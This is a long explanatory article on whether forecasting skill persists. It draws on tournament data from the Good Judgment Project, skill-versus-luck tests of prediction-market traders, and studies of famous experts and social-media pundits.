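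Leaving out superforecasters lowers the correlation because it removes about a sixth of the people, all from the top, and makes those left more alike. Only 2% of each group qualified each season, but superforecasters were a much larger share of the people who carried on. In Season 3 there were 126 of them, while Atanasov and colleagues' comparisons with the previous season cover 412 ordinary forecasters and 237 ordinary traders. The 0.65 correlation covers everybody, so it includes the large and lasting gap between superforecasters and the rest, some of which may come from the elite teams.

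Because of these differences, we can only roughly estimate how much true accuracy changes from year to year. According to a passage Kokotajlo quotes, people in the first two seasons tried 121 of the 199 questions on average, or about 60 a year. If random halves of about 21.5 questions correlate at 0.75, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a 60-question record a reliability of about 0.89. Scores from different years would also correlate at about 0.89 if everyone's true accuracy stayed the same. Correcting the reported 0.65 for luck raises it only to about 0.73. The same correction raises the two rank correlations to between 0.4 and 0.5, which is probably too low because of the missing superforecasters and the filled-in scores.

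Luck in how events turn out therefore explains only part of the change from one year to the next. The rest comes from changes in the forecasters, their effort or the questions. A forum user's record from last year deserves more weight than an equally long one from several years ago, though these figures don't show how much more.

The 70% is harder to interpret. Atanasov and colleagues write that superforecasters kept their status unless they dropped out or asked to leave, so nobody could lose it through bad forecasts. About 85% of the Season 3 superforecasters (107 of 126) returned as superforecasters in Season 4. The 70% presumably measures something else, and Kokotajlo takes it to mean the share who were in the top 2% again.

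If so, 70% is surprisingly high. With normally distributed scores and a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of one year's top 2% would be in the top 2% the next year. For 70% to stay there, the correlation would have to be about 0.95, higher than any in the table. Either the 70% figure is based on a looser definition of staying at the top, or something that happened to superforecasters helped them stay there.

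### A second tournament

IARPA started the Hybrid Forecasting Competition in 2017 to find good ways to combine human forecasts with computer models. It had two seasons of six to eight months. The organisers assigned forecasters at random to three research groups, so no group could win by recruiting better people. Himmelstein and colleagues belonged to one of these groups.

In the first season, the forecasters were volunteers who signed up on the open web. Among 326 people with at least five forecasts each, the correlation between accuracy on two sets of 94 questions was 0.36. In the second season, the researchers recruited 547 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the correlation was 0.54. The paid group may have included both conscientious people and people who clicked through as fast as they could, which would make differences in accuracy easier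 to detect. The paid forecasters may also have answered more questions each.

This is useful confirmation because the participants and questions were different. But it is a weaker test of persistence than the Good Judgment Project, because each correlation comes from a single season, so forecasters did not have a year in which to lose interest or change jobs.

Tests of reasoning and number skills can help predict the accuracy of newcomers, who have no track record. People in the competition took these tests before forecasting began, and their scores had correlations of about 0.15 to 0.20 with accuracy in the first season and up to 0.30 in the second. Himmelstein and colleagues found that the tests were useful early on, but that past accuracy became the better predictor as more questions resolved.

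Data from the Good Judgment Project support this. Atanasov and Himmelstein tried to predict people's accuracy on half of their questions using a statistical method that drops predictors that add too little. When they included accuracy on the other half as a predictor, the method dropped intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness and education, but kept a few measures of how people forecast, such as the size of their updates. A site with a few dozen resolved forecasts from someone therefore has little reason to ask about their education.

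### Were superforecasters found or made?

The project put superforecasters in teams with other top performers, invited them to workshops with their travel paid, and gave them a flattering title. If they stayed accurate, the reason could be this treatment rather than any ability they already had. This matters for a forum, which can show users' scores but can't give its best users a dozen excellent colleagues.

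The treatment probably did help. People in the top 2% of a bell curve average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, they should average about 1.6 the next year. But *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), by Mellers, Tetlock and others from the project, reports that for two years in a row, superforecasters did not regress to the mean as expected. Some of the luck in their first score must have disappeared, so something else must have improved for the group to do as well as before. The result is therefore not proof that their success was pure skill, though people sometimes cite it that way. Mellers and her colleagues conclude that superforecasters were "partly discovered and partly created".

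A comparison within the elite teams fits this conclusion. In Season 3, newly promoted superforecasters had Brier scores of about 0.19 to 0.20, while those who had already spent a season there scored about 0.17. The extra year may have made the veterans better, but the less able or less keen members of the original group may also have left.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the elite teams did significantly better than every other group, and their members were more likely to share news and ask each other questions.

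But the treatment can't explain all of the persistence, because ordinary forecasters were consistent too. The 0.75 comes from 515 people who worked alone, and the rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 exclude everyone who became a superforecaster. The similar figures from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition don't depend on elite teams either.

The last season also provides a test of selection with much less treatment. The project put 122 superforecasters in a market where everyone traded independently. Of these, 98 had spent the previous season working alone, either in an ordinary market or in a group without teams, so most had never belonged to an elite team. Their market's prices had a Brier score of 0.173 over 136 questions, 20% lower than the 0.215 for a market of 404 ordinary traders. The gap between elite and ordinary teams was only slightly larger, at 23%. These scores are for whole crowds,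 not individuals, and some of the superforecasters may have worked harder because of their new title. Still, choosing people by their past results produced most of the advantage without putting them in teams.

Atanasov and colleagues also broke these crowd scores down into the components of Murphy's formula. The elite crowds' whole advantage came from discrimination, and they were no better calibrated than the ordinary crowds. Atanasov and Himmelstein found a similar pattern among individuals, whose overall accuracy was more closely related to discrimination than to calibration. A slightly overconfident user may therefore be worth following if they generally give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

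### The dispute over teams and training

The project also gave some ordinary forecasters, chosen at random, less than an hour of training in probability. Kokotajlo quotes the researchers' finding that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained forecasters were better to begin with, although they could still have behaved differently afterwards. Kokotajlo also cites Tetlock and Gardner's figure that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals.

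Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, argue that this is what happened. They reanalysed the first two years with an item response model meant to separate forecasting ability from other influences on scores. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when, so some may have raised their scores by picking easy ones and answering late. After allowing for such strategies, Hauenstein and colleagues found that the benefits of teams and training mostly shrank or disappeared, and in some cases the effects became harmful.

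This weakens the idea that the project created good forecasters, but it also makes it less clear what the project discovered. In the same model, strategic habits distinguished superforecasters from other people, so some of what persists from season to season could be a talent for playing the tournament.

In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replied that accurate forecasters need to be skilled at choosing questions and timing their forecasts. Mellers proposed a joint experiment with the critics, which would settle much of the argument. Everyone would answer every question within the same period, and the experimenters would vary training and teams as before.

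The project's ranking limited what forecasters could gain by skipping hard questions or waiting to forecast. Anyone who skipped a question received the group's average score for it, and the same applied to each day before a person's first forecast. Waiting could protect a weak forecaster from a bad early guess, but it couldn't by itself put anyone in the top 2%. The ranking still favoured people who kept their forecasts up to date, as any daily average does.

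A forum user who comments only when they have some basis for a prediction will post more reliable predictions. This helps people who read those predictions, but not someone who asks the user about a subject they would normally avoid. A relative score, which compares a forecast with the crowd's at the same moment, is less affected by this selectivity than a plain Brier score.

### Other subjects, distant events and longer periods

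In *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) tested whether people who forecast well on one type of question also forecast well on others. They studied 743 people who forecast 199 events over the project's first two years. They sorted the questions by region, length and the kind of answer required, and scored each person separately on each type. People who did well on one type tended to do well on the others, so somebody who was good at forecasting events in Latin America was probably also good on China. A single general ability accounted for much of the variation.

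But all of these questions were about politics and economics, and most ran for only a few months. Atanasov and Himmelstein say that evidence from other fields is still limited. Someone who forecasts elections well may know how often governments fall and where to find good polls, but this knowledge doesn't help much in predicting which programming language will become popular. A site that covers several subjects should therefore keep separate scores, as Ana's profile did, until it has enough data to see whether they are correlated.

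Good forecasters also keep their advantage as they look further ahead, up to about a year. Kokotajlo cites a finding from *Superforecasting* that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. This is hard to explain by late timing alone, though the elite teams may have contributed. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, discrimination on short-term questions correlated at 0.44 with discrimination on long-term ones. But the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, and past accuracy is no guide to who will be right on questions that nobody can predict.

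The tournament results are even weaker evidence about whether people stay accurate for many years, because the correlations above compare either neighbouring seasons or questions from the same period. A comment archive like Hacker News covers more than a decade, and two quite different accounts of skill would fit the same one-year correlation.

Suppose people's true accuracy in one year has a correlation of 0.7 with their true accuracy the next. If everyone has a permanent level of ability plus a temporary part, such as free time, that changes completely each year, the correlation would still be 0.7 after ten years. If instead ability drifts, so that each year's level depends only on the year before, the correlation after ten years would be 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 0.03, and a record from 2015 would be almost useless for predicting accuracy today.

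Comparing Season 1 of the Good Judgment Project with Season 4 would help show whether forecasting ability is permanent or drifts. The correlation between people's true accuracy in the two seasons would be about 0.7 if ability is permanent, but only about 0.34 if it drifts. The best forecasters from Season 1 spent the next three years in elite teams, which would complicate the comparison, but researchers could leave those forecasters out. Until somebody publishes this comparison, a forum should probably show recent and older scores separately.

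### Clues when a record is short

Most forum users will never have dozens of resolved forecasts, so readers may want other signs of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared several among the 515 forecasters who worked alone. In this table a higher number means that people with more of the quality were more accurate:

| Sign | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Makes small updates | 0.45 |
| Updates often | 0.32 |
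| Does well on reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Knows a lot about politics | 0.10 |
| Describes themselves as open-minded | 0.10 |
| Rates their own expertise highly | 0.00 |
| Has an advanced degree | −0.01 |

Forecasters' behavior predicted their accuracy better than their descriptions of themselves did. Of the options listed in an informal poll of 30 Twitter users, the best predictor was the size of forecasters' updates. Fewer than 20% of respondents picked it, while 40% picked open-mindedness.

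Small updates may be a good sign because they show the first forecast was sensible. If Ben moves from 60% to 65% to 72% as news comes in, he was never far from his final view. Somebody who jumps from 20% to 85% must have been badly wrong in one of the two forecasts, unless something dramatic happened in between. Frequent updates also directly improve a daily score. Neither finding means that a poor forecaster would become good by making smaller changes.

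Forum users don't usually post updates, but some return to the same subject for years. If someone was sure in March that a company would fail, a reader could check whether they became a little less sure after its good results in June, ignored the results, or suddenly predicted huge success.

How people explain their forecasts is also related to their accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein summarise a 2021 study by Karvetski and colleagues, who analysed such explanations in two datasets. People tended to be more accurate if they compared the case with similar past ones (correlations of 0.18 and 0.32), weighed opposing considerations (0.20 and 0.28) or wrote more (0.12 and 0.22). Those who wrote more about the future tended to be less accurate.

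Suppose two users comment on a small airline that has just lost its largest investor. One writes, "They're finished. The whole industry is about to change and they can't see it." The other writes, "Most airlines this size that lost a big backer were gone within three years, though this one owns its planes, so it may last longer." These results favour the second writer, who starts from what happened to similar companies and then gives a reason for adjusting. This is only a modest reason to trust the second writer, because with a correlation of 0.3, the person with more of the quality is the more accurate of a pair about 60% of the time.

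Some signs of accuracy also depend on the setting. A 2020 study by Zong and colleagues, covered by the same review, found that people on Good Judgment Open who expressed more uncertainty were more accurate, but the opposite was true for forecasts of company earnings. Perhaps admitting doubt about politics shows good judgment, while analysts who hedge about next quarter's profit know less about the company. A technology forum could resemble either case, so it would need to test these signs on its own users before relying on them.

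Tetlock and Himmelstein (2024) developed short cognitive tests that predict how well people will forecast, without waiting for events to resolve. They use item response models to choose which tests each person should take and how many. This approach would suit an employer hiring analysts better than a forum, where few people would take a test before commenting.

A forum can still use the written signs to improve the shrinkage described earlier. With the lower of the two reliabilities, pulling scores towards the forum's average of −0.02 gave estimates of −0.006 for Eli, who had made five forecasts, and +0.030 for Fay, who had made 100. Suppose both regularly compare new cases with old ones, and other users who do this average +0.01. Pulling Eli's and Fay's scores towards that average instead raises their estimates to about +0.021 and +0.039. Eli's estimate changes three times as much because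 he has made so few forecasts.

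## Trading records: do winning traders keep winning

Prediction markets keep a record of every bet, so researchers can follow far more people there than in any tournament. On exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%, and anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can buy. But profit is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because people with good forecasts can lose money.

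### How profit differs from accuracy

Suppose a trader puts the chance of an event at p when the price is q, and buys 2 × (p − q) contracts, so that they bet more the further they are from the market. (If the number is negative, they sell.) Ignoring costs,

profit = relative score + (p − q)²

where the baseline for the relative score is the market price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* proves a more general version. If enough people are willing to trade near the current price, a forecaster who beats the price on a proper score will make money on average by betting in this way.

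The last term is never negative, so traders can also profit from forecasts that are worse than the market's. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the trader says 90%. The trader's expected Brier score is worse than the market's by 0.08, but each contract costs 50 cents and pays 60 cents on average. To make money, the trader only has to be on the right side of the price, while the Brier score also penalises a forecast that is much too high or too low.

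With other ways of betting, a forecaster can score better than the market and still lose money. In another of the paper's examples, the market puts three candidates at 10%, 89% and 1%, a forecaster puts them at 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster has the better expected Brier score, mostly because they give the market's favourite a lower chance. If the forecaster bets on the first candidate, where the gap from the market is largest, they pay 10 cents for a contract worth 5 cents on average.

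A trader's earnings also depend on the size of each bet. Suppose Ivo makes twenty bets at 50 cents and wins fifteen, an excellent record. If he stakes $10 on nineteen of the bets and $500 on one of the losers, he loses $390 overall. Atanasov and colleagues expected earnings to be a less reliable measure than Brier scores because a single question can determine a trader's result for the whole season.

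Traders who pick the winning side more often can still earn less if they buy later, even when everyone stakes the same amount. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises research by Joshua Della Vedova on 222 million trades. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. On average, automated traders bought more than eight days before the outcome and ordinary traders about three days before, when the price of the likely winner had often risen. If a winning contract pays $1, someone who pays 85 cents and is right 80% of the time loses an average of 5 cents a contract, while someone who pays 50 cents and is right 55% of the time gains 5 cents.

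Della Vedova concludes that forecasting and getting a good price are nearly independent skills. But the study measures forecasting by hit rate, which gives full credit for easy predictions. A relative score would compare the late buyer's forecast with the 85-cent price and show that the buyer had added nothing.

Traders can also earn money without predicting the event. Someone who offers to buy at 48 cents and sell at 52 makes 4 cents if other traders accept both offers, whatever the outcome. This is called providing liquidity. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that successful traders tended to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful traders tended to accept existing ones. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices reduce the profits of people who trade often, even when their forecasts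 are good.

Some profits may come from inside information. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a special forces soldier with using classified plans for the capture of Venezuela's president to make about $410,000 on thirteen Polymarket trades. If the charge is true, the trades were accurate forecasts, but they don't show how well the soldier would forecast anything else. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' results.

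### The sign-randomization test

In April 2026 Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung posted a working paper in which they try to separate skilled traders from lucky ones. It covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. Nechepurenko explains that the method estimates how much each account would have made if it had chosen its side at random.

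The researchers keep the account's events, markets, prices, bet sizes and timing unchanged. For each event, they randomly either leave all the account's trades as they were or swap its purchases and sales. They add up the profit from this invented history and repeat the process 10,000 times. If the real profit beats 95% of the invented ones, they class the account as skilled.

Suppose Ivo opens a new account and makes $70, $40, $25 and $10 on four events, then loses $20 on a fifth, for a total profit of $125. Reversing an event's outcome turns a gain into an equal loss, or a loss into an equal gain, so five events have 32 possible histories. Three of them, or 9.4%, give a profit of at least $125, so the test classifies him as lucky. If he had won $20 on the last event instead, only one history in 32 would match his total, and the test would classify him as skilled. With four events there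 are only 16 histories, so even a trader who won on every event could not be classified as skilled.

It is much harder to pass the test by luck than to rank high by profit. If a trader makes $10,000 on one event and loses $10 on each of twenty others, about half of the invented histories will also include the $10,000 gain. When the researchers applied the test to three accounts that bet on the Venezuelan operation shortly before it happened, it classed all three as lucky, because it can't detect skill from one event.

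| Class | Share of accounts | Real profit |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% | Better than 95% of invented histories |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | Positive, but within the range of luck |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | Negative, but within the range of luck |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% | Worse than 95% of invented histories |
| Market makers | 0.1% | Classed separately, as liquidity providers |

The 3.14% is not by itself evidence that any account is skilled. If every account chose its side by tossing a coin, up to 5% would still beat 95% of their invented histories. The share expected from luck is lower if the total includes accounts with too few events to pass, and it isn't clear whether it does. Nechepurenko writes that the test covered only accounts that had traded in at least ten events, but the 54,477 accounts classed as skilled are 3.14% of about 1.7 million, which is nearly every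 account.

Testing the same accounts twice gives better evidence. The researchers split the events at random into two sets, and 44% of the accounts that passed on one set passed again on the other. If passing were pure luck, no more than about 5% would have. The comparable repeat rate for mutual funds is about 10%. Nechepurenko attributes that figure to published studies of funds, but The Jerusalem Post reports that the researchers ran a parallel test themselves.

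Lucky winners, meaning those who failed the test, took about 69% of all gains, while skilled winners and market makers together took just over 30%. According to The Jerusalem Post, only 12% of the top earners beat the simulations, and about 60% of the lucky winners later lost money. If a site put a badge beside its highest earners, most of the badges would therefore go to traders who had been lucky.

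"Skilled" also covers several abilities. Nechepurenko points out that the test could pick out a basketball bettor who reads injury news quickly, a weather modeller, someone exploiting price differences between exchanges, or an insider who trades repeatedly. Sports make up 42% of Polymarket's markets and politics less than 8%. People who regularly earn money by providing liquidity can pass too, unless the researchers have already removed them as market makers. They can pass because reversing a purchase at 48 cents and a sale at 52 turns a 4-cent gain into a 4-cent loss.

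### Profits from one period to the next

Random sets of events come from the same years, as did the random halves of forecasters' questions in the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters' scores on those halves correlated more strongly than their scores in neighbouring seasons. Studies that follow traders' profits forward in time generally find weaker persistence than Gómez-Cram and colleagues did.

Atanasov and colleagues also compared traders' earnings ranks from one season to the next in the project's play-money markets. The correlations were 0.25 and 0.18, against 0.37 and 0.44 for people ranked by Brier score. With a correlation of 0.25, the better of two traders in one season would have about a 58% chance of doing better again in the next. With 0.18, the chance would be about 56%.

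The very top earners did better than one would expect from those figures. Superforecasters chosen for their market earnings were about as accurate as those chosen for their Brier scores when both groups later gave probabilities on the same questions. Being near the top of a market for nine months was therefore a good sign of forecasting ability, at least in a market where nobody could earn real money by providing liquidity.

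On Polymarket, Akey and colleagues found that performance was "modestly persistent" from month to month, but warned that this may reflect sample selection instead of skill. Selection can make results look persistent when losing traders quit. Suppose nobody has skill, people quit after losing more than $1,000 in a month, and researchers study only accounts that are still trading after two months. People with small stakes rarely lose that much, so most of them stay whether they win or lose. People with large stakes stay only if they avoid a heavy loss in both months, so those who remain tend to have good results in both.

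InGame, a gambling news site, concludes more confidently from an earlier version of the research that the winners weren't simply lucky. It reports that contracts bought by the top 2% of traders turned out to be worth 8 to 15 cents more than they cost. But if the top 2% are the traders who made the most money, their contracts would nearly always turn out to be worth more than they cost, even if luck decided everything.

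In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, a conference paper using data up to October 2026, Jia and Sun (2027) studied 1,101 accounts that already had good records. To be included, an account needed, among other things, at least 20 resolved events in the past 180 days, a win rate of at least 65%, and a profit. The odds of making money were 2.63 times as high after a profitable week as after an unprofitable one. An account with a 50% chance after an unprofitable week would therefore have a 72% chance after a profitable one.

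Much of this seems to come from idle accounts. A week with zero profit counted as unprofitable, and an account that is idle one week is likely to be idle the next. Knowing last week's result improved the Brier score of predictions about this week from 0.249 to 0.231. When Jia and Sun excluded weeks that followed a zero-profit week, the score improved only from 0.248 to 0.246.

They also tested whether people could make money by copying these accounts. Their simulated account made 283 small purchases and gained about $44, but it would have lost about $12 without one bet on the cryptocurrency Ethereum that made $56. They then spent about $20 of real money on twenty purchases and lost $3. They paid more than the account they were copying in thirteen of the twenty. Eleven days of small bets is too little evidence to show whether copying works, but copiers generally face higher prices because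 the first buyer takes the cheapest offers.

### Whether the studies disagree

The studies ask different questions:

| Study | Accounts | What has to last | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Cram and colleagues | Classed as skilled | Passing the randomization test | Other events from the same years | 44% pass again |
| Akey and colleagues | Polymarket users | Monthly performance | Another month | Modest persistence |
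| Jia and Sun | 1,101 with good records | Making any profit | Following week | 2.63 times the odds, but fragile |
| Atanasov and colleagues | Ordinary play-money traders | Earnings rank | Next season | Correlations of 0.25 and 0.18 |

A small minority of traders can be very consistent without much effect on the correlation between past and later results across all traders. Suppose 3% of traders have a lasting advantage worth two standard deviations of a month's luck, and the rest have none. The correlation between one month's results and the next would be only about 0.10, because 97% of traders have no lasting advantage. But if researchers selected the traders whose results over four months were better than 95% of those luck alone would produce, about 41% of them would pass the same test over another four months.

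These numbers are invented, but they show that Gómez-Cram's 44% and Akey's modest persistence could both be right. The two teams do disagree about the cause of persistence. Akey and colleagues think the persistence they found may not be skill at all. Gómez-Cram and colleagues could answer much of that question by classifying accounts on events up to the end of 2024 and testing them on events from 2025, as long as they also reported how many accounts had stopped trading.

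In 1997 the economist Mark Carhart found that mutual funds with good returns tended to keep doing well for a while, but that their costs and the kinds of shares they held explained almost all of this. The main exception was the worst funds, whose continued poor returns these factors did not fully explain. In 2010 Laurent Barras, Olivier Scaillet and Russ Wermers estimated how many funds had enough skill to beat the market after costs, and found a significant number before 1996 but almost none by 2006. The 10% figure for funds passing twice is consistent with these findings. Fund managers compete mainly with other professionals, whereas skilled Polymarket traders can also profit from the two-thirds of accounts that lose money.

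Carhart's result also suggests checking whether a prediction-market trader's profits come from the type of contract they buy, since this may earn them money for months without their knowing much about any event. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that Polymarket purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83% on average, while those below 10 cents lost about 19%, although the second figure is very uncertain. Someone who bought only favourites would have won over 90% of the time, easily meeting Jia and Sun's requirement of a 65% win rate, and probably made a little money.

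### One election, thousands of records

In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) studied anonymised trades on Kalshi in the month before the 2024 US presidential election. People who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the money traded. They put 64% of their money in the main contracts on Donald Trump and earned the highest returns of any group. People who made only one trade put 73% of theirs on Kamala Harris and earned the lowest returns.

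Trump's victory decided most of this comparison, so the result doesn't show that experienced traders knew better, though they may have. If Harris had won, the single-trade group would probably have come out ahead with the same bets. The returns come from thousands of accounts, but on the question of who would be president, they all depended on one outcome.

The same problem affects scores for whole forecasting systems. Crane and Strumpf report daily Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 for four betting markets on the national race, and 0.241 to 0.252 for three poll-based models. A market that gave Trump a 58% chance every day would score 0.18 if he won and 0.34 if he lost, while a model that gave him 50% would score 0.25 either way. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states. But Trump won all seven, so any forecaster who gave him a chance a few points higher than the models did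 in each state would also have beaten them.

Crane and Strumpf found that among people with more than 100 trades, the politics of their home area had no relation to whom they bet on. This makes it less likely that heavy traders were just backing their own side, but it doesn't show that they could forecast the next election.

An election can also mislead the sign-randomization test. The test reverses all bets within an event together, so buying Trump and selling Harris in the same contest counts as one bet. But suppose a trader made twelve equal, winning bets on Trump in different contests, such as individual states and the national vote, and Polymarket listed each contest as a separate event. If a random division put six bets in each set, then in each set only one invented history in 64 would match the real profit, and the trader would count as skilled in both because of one correct opinion.

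In Jia and Sun's simulations, fewer than 1% of the accounts their test identified as skilled were false positives when the test allowed for connections between events, compared with between 12.5% and 39.4% when it ignored them.

### Commenters who stake nothing

A forum could give its users imaginary trading records. Suppose Hana writes that a company will "probably" release its new headset by June, when a prediction market puts the chance at 45%. The grader doesn't need to know whether she meant 55% or 85%, because both are above the market price. The grader records that she bought one imaginary contract at 45 cents, which gains 55 cents if she is right and loses 45 cents if she is wrong. Every comment counts as one contract, so stake size doesn't affect the record. Users get no credit for repeating old news, because the grader uses the price at the time of the comment.

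This score is easier to apply to vague language than a Brier score, but it can't show whether Hana is overconfident, since "probably" and "certainly" lead to the same purchase. Like any score based on market prices, it can't be used for most forum predictions.

Real traders' persistence doesn't necessarily extend to people like Hana. The studies tracked accounts whose owners bet repeatedly, on events they chose, and lost money when they were wrong. Crane and Strumpf's findings suggest that people with little at stake let their sympathies affect their bets. On PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract in 2016, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats. People who comment risk no money, so sympathies may affect their comments at least as much. People who rarely bet probably also differ from heavy traders in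 other ways.

Some commenters trade, and may link to a profitable account to support their opinions. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe note that one person can have several accounts. If someone opened ten and used each to guess on five even-money bets, there would be about a 27% chance that at least one account won all five, and they would show that one. It helps to know how many accounts the person has, and whether the profits came from the subject they are commenting on, since a large profit from providing liquidity in basketball markets is no reason to trust someone's opinion about a headset.

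## Are famous and widely followed forecasters more accurate

Few commentators have a public trading account or a profile on a forecasting site, so most readers judge them by how well known they are. A newspaper column or 100,000 followers might be a sign that someone's past predictions were good. Researchers have tested this on political experts, baseball forecasters and people who give stock tips.

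### Experts in demand

The best-known study is *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by Philip Tetlock, who later led the Good Judgment Project with Barbara Mellers. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years, asking them about subjects inside and outside their fields. The experts had more than 12 years' experience on average, and *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that they made 82,361 probability estimates in total.

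Most questions offered three possible outcomes. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10, so a 7 meant a 70% chance.

Tetlock also recorded how often each expert appeared in the media, advised governments or did consulting. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.33 between this measure of fame and overconfidence, so the more famous of two experts would be the more overconfident about 61% of the time. *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, quotes Tetlock as saying the book's major finding was that political experts in general are seriously overconfident. The famous ones therefore tended to be more overconfident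 than a group that was already seriously so.

People sometimes take this to mean that famous experts make worse forecasts, but overconfidence is only one part of inaccuracy. Suppose that Jill, who is often on television, and Karl, whom nobody has heard of, each forecast 100 events, half of which happen:

| | Forecasts | Happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jill | 95% on 50 events, 5% on 50 | 40 of the first 50, 10 of the others | 0.18 |
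| Karl | 60% on 50 events, 40% on 50 | 30 of the first 50, 20 of the others | 0.24 |

Jill is badly overconfident and Karl is perfectly calibrated, but Jill is more accurate because she is much better at telling which events will happen, a skill called discrimination. Atanasov and Himmelstein don't report a correlation between fame and discrimination, so we can't tell from the 0.33 correlation between fame and overconfidence whether Tetlock's famous experts shared Jill's skill or were only overconfident. Either way, readers should usually be less confident in famous experts' forecasts than the experts are.

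The correlation doesn't show what caused the overconfidence either. Producers may prefer guests who sound sure, or experts may grow surer of their opinions after years of being asked for them. Another of Tetlock's results fits the first explanation. Experts who used phrases like "however" and "on the other hand" when explaining their forecasts tended to be less overconfident, with a correlation of about 0.37, and such careful qualifications probably make experts less appealing as television guests.

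Professional standing, another kind of fame, didn't seem to improve accuracy much. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock's view that there is no reason to think contributors to top journals read emerging situations better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers.

Although fame was a poor guide to calibration, an expert's calibration on other questions was a better one:

| Comparison | Calibration | Discrimination |
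|---|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term questions | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Inside and outside the expert's specialty | 0.39 | 0.31 |

An expert who was better calibrated than a colleague on short-term questions would also be better calibrated on long-term ones about 68% of the time. An expert who was better calibrated on questions inside their specialty would also be better calibrated on those outside it about 63% of the time. If a well-known economist has been too sure about inflation, readers can therefore expect some overconfidence about elections too. These figures compare types of question rather than different years, so they show that calibration is partly a general habit but don't measure how long it lasts.

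### Followers of baseball predictions

Television producers choose their guests, so a famous pundit's style may reflect what producers want rather than what viewers want. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, tested what audiences prefer by using Twitter, where people choose whom to follow. They collected over a billion tweets that mentioned baseball teams or their cities around the 2012 playoffs and used word patterns to pick out 1.6 million predictions.

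They measured confidence by the strength of the verb. "The Bears will destroy the Dogs" counted as confident, and "the Bears will beat the Dogs" did not. People with verified accounts who claimed sports expertise counted as professionals, and people who claimed it without a verified account counted as amateurs. Smith and Wooten then estimated how followers varied with confidence and accuracy, allowing for the age of the account, how often its owner tweeted and how much they interacted with other users:

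| | Extra followers for predicting every game correctly | Extra followers for always being confident |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.5% | almost 17% |
| Amateurs | 7% | almost 20% |

Amateurs who sounded more confident also had more followers, even though no network or newspaper tells them how to talk. Smith and Wooten conclude that the demand for confident pundits comes from the public.

The study may understate how much accuracy matters. Follower counts had built up over years, whereas Smith and Wooten measured accuracy over a few weeks. Even if people had been following the best forecasters since 2009, one October's results would be a very noisy measure of who the best were. The sports presenter Mike Greenberg got 15% of his 13 predictions in the sample right, but the standard error for someone guessing that many times is about 14 percentage points. Choice of verbs is probably a steadier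 habit, so a few weeks of tweets can measure it fairly well. Noise therefore weakens the apparent effect of accuracy more than that of confidence.

Science 2.0, a science news site, reports that professionals were right 47% of the time and amateurs 45%, both worse than a coin toss. This is weak evidence that they had no skill, because all 1.6 million predictions were about a few dozen games. If the teams with the most fans happened to lose, nearly everyone would have a poor record. Someone who wrote "destroy" may also have been predicting a large margin of victory, or just showing enthusiasm as a fan, rather than claiming to be certain.

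Neither confidence nor accuracy explains much about who becomes popular. Some accounts have thousands of times as many followers as others, but a professional with 10,000 followers would have only about 11,700 by always being confident and 10,350 by always being right.

### Followers of stock tips

The evidence against follower counts as a sign of accuracy is stronger for stock tips. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) covers 72 million posts by more than 29,000 users of StockTwits, a social network where people discuss shares. The investment writer Steve LeCompte gives the period as July 2013 to January 2017.

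For each user, the researchers calculated what someone would have gained by following that user's tips for the next 20 trading days. A rise in the share price counted as a gain if the user had been positive about the share, and a fall counted as a gain if the user had been negative. The researchers first subtracted the return expected from the share's exposure to the market and to other common influences, such as company size. This works like a baseline forecast, because users get no credit for gains that came from a rising market.

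The average user's tips lost 0.67% a month on this measure, but luck had a large effect. The standard error of a single user's result averaged 4.35 percentage points, so most users' results could not show whether they were good or bad. Kakhbod and colleagues therefore estimated how many users of each type would produce the overall pattern:

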